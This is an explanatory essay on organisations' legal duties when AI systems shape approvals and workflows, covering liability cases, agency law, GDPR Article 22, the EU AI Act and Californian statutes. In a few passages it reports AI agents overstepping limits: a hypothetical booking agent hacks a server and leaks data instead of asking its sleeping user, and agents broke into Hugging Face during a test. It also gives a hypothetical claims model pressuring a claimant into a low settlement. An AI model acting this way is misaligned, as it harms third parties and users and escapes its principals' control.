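# Delegated authority in AI systems: what organisations owe when models shape approvals, recommendations and workflows

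## What it means to give a model authority

Delegated authority in AI is the power an organisation gives a software system to make or shape decisions, within limits the organisation sets. Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies have given scoring software this power for years. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists insurance, loans and jobs among the things that organisations already let algorithms decide. Newer systems, called AI agents, can plan and carry out steps with software tools as well as produce text or scores, so a company can have one open a customer's file, check it against the policy, write the letter and make the payment. Governments are moving in the same direction. *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems* (Howarth, 2026) cites an OECD report on 200 government uses of AI, of which 57% automated, streamlined or tailored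 services and 45% supported decisions, sense-making or forecasting.

Many of these decisions are consequential, meaning they materially affect someone's job, credit, housing, health care, benefits or a similar interest. When a system gets one wrong, someone has to correct it, explain it and perhaps pay for it. Lawyers, engineers and regulators disagree about who must do this and what duties they had before the error.

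Organisations delegated limited authority long before software existed. A company lets a clerk approve spending up to a fixed sum and sends anything larger to a manager, whose own authority is also limited. A public official holds only the powers that the law confers, and must weigh every relevant consideration and no irrelevant one when using them, as the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) explains for England and Wales. In the law of agency, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises, an agent can bind a principal to third parties when acting within the authority that the principal gave or appeared to give. In each case the power goes to a person, whom the organisation can discipline and others can sue. Much of the difficulty in giving authority to a model arises because it can be neither disciplined nor sued.

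### Degrees of delegation

Suppose a customer claims 180 euros for a dropped phone. A system with the least authority only *informs* the clerk, for instance by summarising the file. With more authority, it can *rank or route* the claim, by moving it near the front of a queue or sending it to the fraud team. It can *recommend* an outcome, such as paying the 180 euros, for the clerk to sign. It can *approve* the claim, so that the payments department pays without asking anyone else. Or it can *act* by releasing the money, writing to the customer and closing the file.

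Engineers have graded automation like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, tools, computer and request (a study of generative AI's economic impact) the same and vary only the division of work. At the first level, the user plans the research and the agent offers search terms and summaries. At the third, the agent plans and does the research, while the user comments and asks for changes but cannot take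 over. If they are right, an organisation can't credibly claim that its system's freedom to act came with its intelligence, because someone, possibly the vendor, chose the level.

However, a scale of user involvement leaves out the customer or applicant, who has the most to lose. Feng and colleagues treat the user as whoever issues the request, which inside an organisation is usually a member of staff. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, fills part of this gap by also classifying tasks by criticality (how bad a failure would be) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects). Sending an email, for example, is harder to undo than drafting one. An agent that tidies a folder unsupervised may need less monitoring than a tool that only recommends which tenants to evict.

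There is also a dispute about where on the ladder authority begins. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, holds that a system which only advises influences decisions without exercising authority. That definition suits someone designing access controls, who needs to know which commands the software can execute. But it is too narrow for working out what an organisation owes, because a system can determine an outcome without executing anything.

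Ranking is the clearest case. Say an employer receives 2,000 applications, a model ranks them, and a recruiter has time to read 100. The recruiter formally decides who gets an interview, but chooses only among those 100. The ranking has ruled out the other 1,900 without anyone reading them. Defaults have a less visible effect. If a form opens with "decline" already selected, the clerk is free to disagree, but doing so may take a written reason and a supervisor's signature, while agreeing takes one click. Howarth describes how staff tend to start treating an advisory output as a benchmark and then as the rule, while responsibility formally stays with humans. His argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it establishes a mechanism but not how often it operates.

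Courts may look mainly at a model's formal role in a decision. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case that the Law Commission discusses, a judge based a man's sentence partly on a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending. The tool's method was a trade secret, and the man argued that using it violated his right to due process. The state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge, in part because the score had not been the only factor in the sentence. That is reasonable to consider, but one factor among several can still decide the result. The Law Commission also warns that an error in a system's output could carry over into the human decision and make that decision unlawful too.

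### An insurer with 1,000 claims a day

A hypothetical insurer handles 1,000 claims a day. A model settles 400 of them on its own, each for 500 euros or less, and sends the other 600 to two reviewers with a recommendation.

On paper, all 600 receive human review, which means a check by a person who can change the system's output before or after it takes effect. Each reviewer has 300 files a day, or 96 seconds per file over eight hours without a break. Suppose that accepting a recommendation takes 30 seconds and overruling it takes five minutes, because the reviewer has to read the evidence and write down a reason. A reviewer who wants to clear the queue can overrule at most 73 of the 300, however many of the recommendations are wrong. (Seventy-three overrulings take 365 minutes and 227 acceptances take about 114, which nearly fills the 480-minute day.) This limit doesn't account for automation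 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Different timings would change the ceiling, but there would still be one. Management theorists call the number of subordinates a manager can effectively supervise the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues argue that organisations need to establish the equivalent for AI, which is the number of agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

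The 400 small claims raise a separate worry. The 500-euro limit resembles the modest limits that companies set for people, which rely on each person working slowly and on colleagues reading the policy differently. A clerk who handles 40 claims a day under that limit can pay out at most 20,000 euros, while the model, handling 400, can pay out 200,000. The model's mistakes are also likely to be correlated. A clerk who misreads a clause affects only the files on one desk, but a model that misreads it may do so in every claim where the clause matters, until somebody notices.

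### Capability, permission and authority

Capability is what a system can do, permission is what its accounts allow, and authority is what it may rightly do. Suppose the insurer's model is accurate on claims of up to 5,000 euros. The IT department gave it a senior clerk's login, which can release payments of up to 10,000, but management authorised it to settle only up to 500. If the model pays a valid claim of 3,000 euros, the software doesn't stop it and the customer is content. The payment still exceeds the model's authority, and a later payment over the limit may also be incorrect.

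Howarth worries that people treat a system's capability as sufficient reason to give it authority. A system that predicts well starts to influence decisions, sometimes because a manager approved the change and sometimes because staff got used to deferring to it. He points out that a system can be useful for sorting cases but unfit to make the final decision on them. A system with little capability can also have a lot of autonomy without cause for alarm. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision.

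Permission is the easiest of the three to inspect, since someone can look up what an account allows. Engineers try to limit it to match authority through least privilege, which means giving a system only the data and powers its task needs. They also keep an audit log, a record of what the system did, on what data and under whose permission.

Authority is harder to pin down, because often nobody wrote it out in full. Caetano and colleagues explain why this matters more with machine learning than it did with staff. In a conventional company, the board sets strategy, management turns it into rules, and front-line employees apply the rules and use discretion in cases the rules don't cover. When a bank automates its loan approvals, managers state an objective, such as long-term profit, and developers supply records of customers who did and did not repay. A learning algorithm finds the patterns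 that go with repayment, and the resulting model estimates each new applicant's probability of repaying. The bank has authorised the goal, but the working rule for rejecting an applicant may be one that no manager wrote, and perhaps one that no manager could read.

### Why the duties stay with the organisation

An AI system, unlike a company, is not a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and answer a claim in court. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, starts from the fact that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so anyone seeking redress has to find a human being or an organisation to hold accountable. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) among the American states with laws that deny AI legal personhood. The article criticises such laws for permanently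 closing a scientific question, but it accepts the concern that motivates many legislators, that companies might shift liability onto their software.

The word "delegation" can mislead here. Tomašev and colleagues define it as a process that includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, whether the recipient is a human or an AI. That definition may be fine for dividing up tasks, but in law responsibility cannot pass to a model, which has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. Caetano and colleagues are more careful and say they do not mean delegation in the legal sense, because algorithms are not legal subjects. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that even agency law excludes them. An organisation that hands a decision to a model therefore keeps whatever duties it had when an employee made that decision.

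An organisation can retain its duties without being liable for every loss. An injured person may first have to establish attribution, the legal step of treating an act as that of a particular person or organisation. Whether the organisation is liable then depends largely on the legal standard. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so an organisation that took every reasonable precaution has not been negligent, even if its system did damage. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. The Law Commission worries about "liability gaps", in which nobody is liable for what a system did. It adds that people and companies also cause harm for which no one is liable, and that a gap needs closing only if it is unsatisfactory.

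Several organisations could also be blamed. The developer builds the underlying model, a vendor sells a finished product or service built on a model, and the deployer uses the system in its own work. The insurer is a deployer, and it may never have seen the data used to train the model it relies on.

### Accountability, and to whom

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional body or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens says "consequences" where others say "sanctions" because an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot impose a penalty, may still be very effective at securing redress. Organisations use "accountable" more loosely,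 often to mean little more than well-intentioned.

Under Bovens's definition, an insurer that publishes its model's error rate has been transparent but has not yet given an account, because no particular forum has questioned it. Consulting customers before the launch doesn't count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. A model also cannot be the actor. A reviewer can ask a language model why it recommended refusal and get a fluent reply, but the Law Commission cautions that such answers are not necessarily reliable. Even if they were, no consequence that a forum could impose would fall on the model.

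Bovens's two practical problems also apply to a private insurer, although he was writing about public institutions, particularly European ones, and an insurer has no voters. One, which he calls the problem of many eyes, is that an organisation answers to several forums, each with its own idea of good conduct. The insurer may owe duties to the people affected, who want a correct and prompt decision, and to other outsiders, such as a garage waiting for its bill to clear. It may also owe duties to the staff who sign off, who could be blamed for a file they had 96 seconds to read. Regulators want evidence that the firm follows the rules, and owners want costs and losses kept down. These interests conflict. For example, doubling the number of reviewers would help claimants and reviewers but cost the owners money.

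The other is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who did what. One remedy is to hold the organisation to account rather than look for a culprit. Another is to judge each individual by their actual contribution, which Bovens considers morally far more adequate than blaming people for their rank or membership. The second remedy is harder to apply when a model is involved, because the reviewer whose name is on the decision may have contributed the least to it.

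There are five competing views on what an organisation owes once it has given a system authority. The first is that the organisation must answer for the system's acts as it would for its own. The second is that a person must make the decision. The third is that the organisation's first duty is to the people affected, to whom it owes reasons and an appeal. The fourth is that its core duty is to keep the system under control. The fifth is that developers and vendors share the responsibility. The disagreement comes down to four questions: whether human review catches errors, whether an organisation can know what its system can reach and how it fails, who should bear a loss that nobody foresaw, and whether duties of notice and audit change conduct.

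## The view that the organisation answers for its system's acts

An organisation that uses an AI system chooses its task, keeps the savings and can insure against its errors, while the people affected usually have no say. On this view, that is reason enough to treat the system's output as the organisation's own act, just as a letter from an insurer's claims department is the insurer's letter, whoever typed it.

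The best argument for this view is that without it, companies could escape liability by replacing people with software. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) and his co-author Nathan Sanders ask why a company would go on hiring writers, lawyers or doctors if software were cheaper and also absolved the employer of every mistake. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not, in general, lower anyone's duty of care. If a clerk at an insurer refuses a valid claim, the insurer has to put it right. If a model could refuse the same claim at no legal risk, the insurer would avoid both the salary and the liability, and the claimant would lose the right to have the mistake corrected because the insurer had replaced the clerk.

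The rule doesn't make the old duty stricter, so an insurer that answered only for carelessness when clerks did the work would still answer only for that.

### A chatbot's advice on bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets and applied within a week. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

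In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who heard the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity is Rivers's paraphrase, though retellings, including Schneier's, tend to present it as the airline's own. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

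That established whose statement it was, but Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a loss. Rivers found all five. He wrote that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another, and that the airline hadn't explained why they should have to double-check. The airline also pointed to its contract terms but failed to produce them. Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

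The Moffatt decision has had more attention than its legal weight justifies. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and Hedley (2024) called the analysis rather superficial in a message to fellow lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. The reasoning on carelessness is especially thin, because Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. An airline that could show thorough testing might win on that point, though the chatbot's words would still count as the airline's.

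### Google's AI summaries

A German court has since examined the question in much more depth. The Munich Regional Court I gave its judgment on 28 May 2026, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates for searches. When someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, the overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies that run subscription traps. Two related publishing companies asked for an injunction.

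PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) sets out the court's written reasons. German courts had long held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to extend that protection to the overviews, partly because these presented the material in their own words and under their own headings. More importantly, the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. The first source cited, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publishers at all. The judges also worried that victims would have no adequate remedy, since they couldn't sue the source websites for statements those sites had never made.

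Google argued that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The court replied that, under a principle of German press law, casual readers may take a self-contained statement at face value, and the speaker is not excused because they could have looked it up. It added that a summary would be much less useful if readers always had to verify it. The same reasoning applies well beyond search, since a company that offers people quick answers and benefits when they rely on them can't easily blame them for doing so.

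Google told The Decoder, for its report *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), that the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. That might be a fair defence when an overview accurately summarises a false article, but not when it makes a connection that appears in no article.

However, the ruling is only an interim order, backed by fines of up to 250,000 euros for each repetition, and it awards no damages. The judges also left open whether Google has to act before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained on 2 February and a similar summary still appeared on 10 February. Google has said it will appeal, according to DW's report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026).

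### Tool or agent

On 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he would resist describing AI agents as autonomous actors with "wills and desires of their own". The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct* reports that he compared them to tools, arguing that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that audit trails from recent incidents showed the systems carrying out instructions, and that existing law should be used before anyone writes more. Ferguson was talking about developers, but his reasoning applies to whoever gives the instruction, which in a claims department is the insurer.

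Schneier prefers to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He argues that a company answers for errors by the writers it hires and is bound by a contract that its human agent signs in its name.

When a human agent exceeds their authority, the principal sometimes avoids responsibility. A builder who drives a nail through a water pipe has no such defence, because a tool has no authority of its own. Ferguson's comparison of the system to a tool therefore gives the organisation fewer excuses, but it fits best when the system did what someone told it to do.

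California has written part of this view into law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings, which is broad enough to include a model that only scores loan applicants. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's federation of labour unions among the supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, as opponents.

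The statute may change less than either side expected, because it removes a defence without creating a new ground for liability. Californians were already responsible for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company barred from arguing that the system acted on its own may use much the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. Courts will have to distinguish between the two arguments.

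### Borrowing from the law of agency

Agency law has long dealt with unauthorised acts. A legal briefing on Mondaq applies three of its doctrines to AI, and each fits the insurer whose model is authorised to settle claims only up to 500 euros.

*Actual authority* exists when the principal has shown the agent, by words or conduct, that it may act. The 500-euro setting is express authority. If managers watched the model settle 700-euro claims for months and did nothing, a court might find that they had given it implied authority to settle those too.

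*Apparent authority* depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal did. An insurer may therefore have to honour an offer of 3,000 euros sent on its letterhead, even if the offer exceeds an internal limit that the customer knows nothing about.

*Ratification* occurs when a principal knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act. Suppose an insurer's model, with no authority to bargain, persuades a claimant to take half of what the policy provides. If the insurer finds out and keeps the saving, it can't later disown the deal.

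The rules of agency law apply to software only by analogy. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law, requires the agent to consent to act for the principal, and software can't consent. Software also can't pay compensation, whereas a human agent who claims authority they don't have may owe it to the person they misled. Apparent authority is the easiest rule to apply to software because it depends on the organisation's conduct and the customer's belief, so the agent's state of mind hardly matters. The analogy can also lead a court to treat the software's vendor as the agent. A federal court in California let discrimination claims against Workday, which sells hiring software, proceed on the theory that the company was the employers' agent.

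Legislators have partly avoided the problem for contracts. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute that lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms.

### Intent without a mind

Deciding whose act it was doesn't settle every case, because many laws also depend on what the actor knew or intended. The main American hacking statute, for example, requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly equipped to deal with AI agents, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. If a company's AI agent breaks into a server, the company can say that none of its staff intended the break-in.

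Ayres and Balkin answer with two techniques that the law already uses for corporations, which have no single mind, and for people whose thoughts a court can't read. The first is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The second is to apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the actor was thinking. Where liability would depend on whether a human acted knowingly or recklessly, they would make it depend on whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care. Where the law sets a higher standard than reasonable care, as it does for someone managing another person's money, the program's operator would have to meet that standard.

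Ayres and Balkin base their justification on why the law ever requires a guilty mind. American public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because fear of lawsuits would otherwise deter people from honest criticism. They argue that a program has no liberty to protect and that fear can't deter it from speaking.

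But the company running the program can be deterred. If it were liable for careless falsehoods about politicians, while a newspaper was liable only for knowing or reckless ones, its safest course would be to stop the program from discussing politicians. Ayres and Balkin anticipate an appeal to the audience's right to hear, and reply that the audience's interest doesn't protect a speaker who defames someone knowingly or recklessly. That's true, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot's audience should get less protection than a newspaper's. The objection is much weaker for private decisions on claims, loans and job applications, which contribute little to public debate.

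In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts weigh several factors to decide when AI conduct counts as intentional for a particular legal rule, without making the AI a legal person.

### Trades at 250 times the market rate

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how far a court may go in holding people to contracts made by their software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders that kept its market liquid, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but neglected to update the program. The program stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and the existing orders ran down over six days.

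B2C2, a trading firm, used software that set its prices from the orders on Quoine's trading platform. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running if there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. On 19 April, with hardly any orders left, the platform calculated that two customers trading on credit no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

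Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, this can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about something fundamental and the other either knew of the mistake or behaved unconscionably when it should have known.

Four of the five judges rejected the defence. They held that there was no mistake about the terms, since both sides' programs had worked as designed. Even if there had been a mistake, the people involved didn't know the trades were happening, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Because the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the majority looked to the programmer's knowledge from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake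 would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. They found neither. He had thought such trades unlikely and had chosen the price mainly to protect his firm. His email to Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently" was sent the next morning, after the contracts had been made.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances. He wrote that anyone would have recognised a serious malfunction, as B2C2 did as soon as it looked. Nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or a third party, so he would have allowed the reversal. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords". The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human looking over the deal, because the parties had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a chance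 to review a trade before it went through.

Quoine ran the platform and forgot the update, so on the view that organisations answer for their systems, it is reasonable that Quoine should bear the consequences. But that view doesn't explain why B2C2 should receive a windfall of some 3,000 bitcoin.

The majority's test would also work badly for AI systems that learn from data. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* notes that the test suited software that followed its instructions exactly every time, which AI agents mostly don't do. If a trained model had set the price, there might be no programmer who chose it, and a court asking what the programmer knew would usually find that they knew nothing. Firms could then use automation to avoid the doctrine of mistake altogether. Low and Mik, commenting on the trial judgment, had warned of a similar immunity for anyone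 who contracts by algorithm. The majority quoted them and replied that a programmer need only have contemplated the type of mistake, not its details, but that reply still depends on a programmer having chosen the price.

Mance's question could still be answered, because it concerns how a person would understand the outcome. He relies on an objective standard, as Ayres and Balkin do. Theirs makes it harder for an organisation to escape liability, while his releases a party from a deal that was obviously an error. Combining the two standards probably gives the best version of this view. Air Canada's chatbot offered a refund on plausible terms, so the airline should have to pay. If the chatbot had offered free flights for life, no reasonable customer would have believed it, and the airline should not have been bound.

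### When the system departs from its instructions

The Business Times describes a harder case from a discussion paper that a Singapore working group published in May 2026. A woman tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The agent needs her data, but the server holding it is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks in and leaks other people's personal information in the process. Its reasoning log records that this was a serious step and that the agent would normally have checked with her, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

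Ferguson's tool comparison gives no clear answer here, because the answer depends on how broadly one describes the instruction. The log would show that the agent was following an instruction to book the class, but also that nobody had told it to break into anything.

Employment law is a better guide. A delivery company generally answers for a crash its driver causes on a delivery, even if it had forbidden the driver to speed. It may escape liability if the driver had abandoned the job to run a private errand. An AI agent has no private errands to run, and the class-booking agent broke into the server to book the class. So unless an outsider has hijacked the system, a departure from instructions is a weak reason to stop treating its acts as the organisation's.

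An injured person may still struggle to prove the rest of the claim. Negligence usually requires that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and The Business Times doubts that anyone could foresee a cyberattack from a request to book a class. That doubt is less convincing now, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A company that now gives an agent broad network access will find it hard to call a break-in unforeseeable. Causation may be harder to prove, because the fault could lie in the user's request, the deployer's safety rules or the model's training, and the people whose data leaked can't inspect any of them.

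People harmed by an AI agent may not know whom to sue. A paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols. Each acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. AI agents have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for them. Someone whose data leaked from a server may have no idea whose agent broke in, whereas a claimant with a refusal letter from an insurer knows to hold the insurer responsible.

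## The view that a person must decide

On this view, some decisions call for judgement, mercy or attention to the individual, so a person should make them even if the organisation accepts full liability for its software. Making the organisation pay for the software's mistakes may not satisfy someone who wanted a person to consider their case.

The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads an employer's timecards and flags a worker as chronically absent. A manager who opens the worker's file finds a period of protected leave. The software counted the absences correctly but had no record of the leave. A more capable system with access to the whole file might have found it, so this part of the argument gets weaker as models improve.

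The argument from mercy is stronger. Australian tax law lets the Commissioner of Taxation cancel interest on a late payment if "special circumstances" make that fair and reasonable. A model could recommend the same waiver as an official, but forgiving a debt is an exception to the rules, and somebody has to be willing to defend it. A named official can also be questioned and can refuse instructions. A clerk told to reject every claim from one neighbourhood can object, warn a regulator or resign. A model may refuse some instructions too, but the organisation can retrain it or replace it with one that complies, and a model can't give evidence in court.

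However, people are slow and inconsistent, and what one official sees as mercy can look like favouritism to another. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the staff, requiring a person to decide means that some applicants lose out for a principle they may not share. The view is therefore most persuasive where the rules leave real discretion and a lot is at stake, and has little force where the only question is a simple fact, such as whether a payment arrived on time.

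### Article 22 and the credit score

The best-known legal version of this view is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

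An organisation may still let a machine decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So even this law often guarantees human intervention only after the machine has decided.

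The word "solely" also seems easy to get around, since a lender could have a clerk sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. It assigns each person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

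The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score, and that the calculation was plainly automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the German court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would have owed her no information about the logic involved because it hadn't made a decision, and the bank generally wouldn't have had that information. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

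According to a commentary on Mondaq, it remains unclear how strongly a lender must draw on the score. Much of the court's reasoning also concerned a gap between two companies, so a later court could limit it to cases where one firm scores and another decides. But the central point should apply more widely. In the earlier example, no recruiter reads the applications of 1,900 job applicants, so the model's ranking determines their outcome at least as firmly as SCHUFA's score determined OQ's. The ruling didn't make credit scoring illegal. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed it.

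In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appears to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

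### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU AI Act addresses the same problem by regulating how systems are designed and staffed. Its main duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in it.

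Neither article generally requires a person to make each decision. Under the AI Act, a bank could let a model decide on loans by itself while trained staff supervise it, though the GDPR might still prohibit that. But for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

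These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describes the rush to amend the AI Act before its August 2026 deadlines. The amendments took effect in July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Even then, they probably won't apply to an insurer that handles claims for dropped phones, because the only insurance uses on the high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

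### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026, generally allows an organisation to leave a significant decision about someone entirely to a machine. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework based on safeguards.

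Automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as medical records or information about religion, are still restricted. They need either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest, combined in the second case with a contract that makes the automated decision necessary or a law that requires or permits it. A British insurer could therefore settle phone claims automatically, but would face much tighter limits on claims that depend on someone's health.

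The statute treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. It doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts. For the intelligence services, the rules on entirely automated processing don't apply if a human being merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. An analyst who could have intervened but never opened the file might satisfy that test. The word "meaningful" should prevent other organisations from relying on such an analyst.

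### Two Californian bans

California has written narrower rules for two kinds of decision. One of them, SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground, though the rule does not stop it from approving treatment. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software also may not base its assessment solely on group data.

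The second law, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports that an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

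The law doesn't define "primarily relies", but once someone shows that an automated system played a part in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it met the requirements. The penalty is 500 dollars per violation, which a large company could easily afford, though public prosecutors can also seek injunctions and punitive damages. Unions can waive the protections in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

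Newsom had vetoed a wider bill in 2025 that would have applied to almost all employment decisions, including hiring (The National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover even innocuous tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

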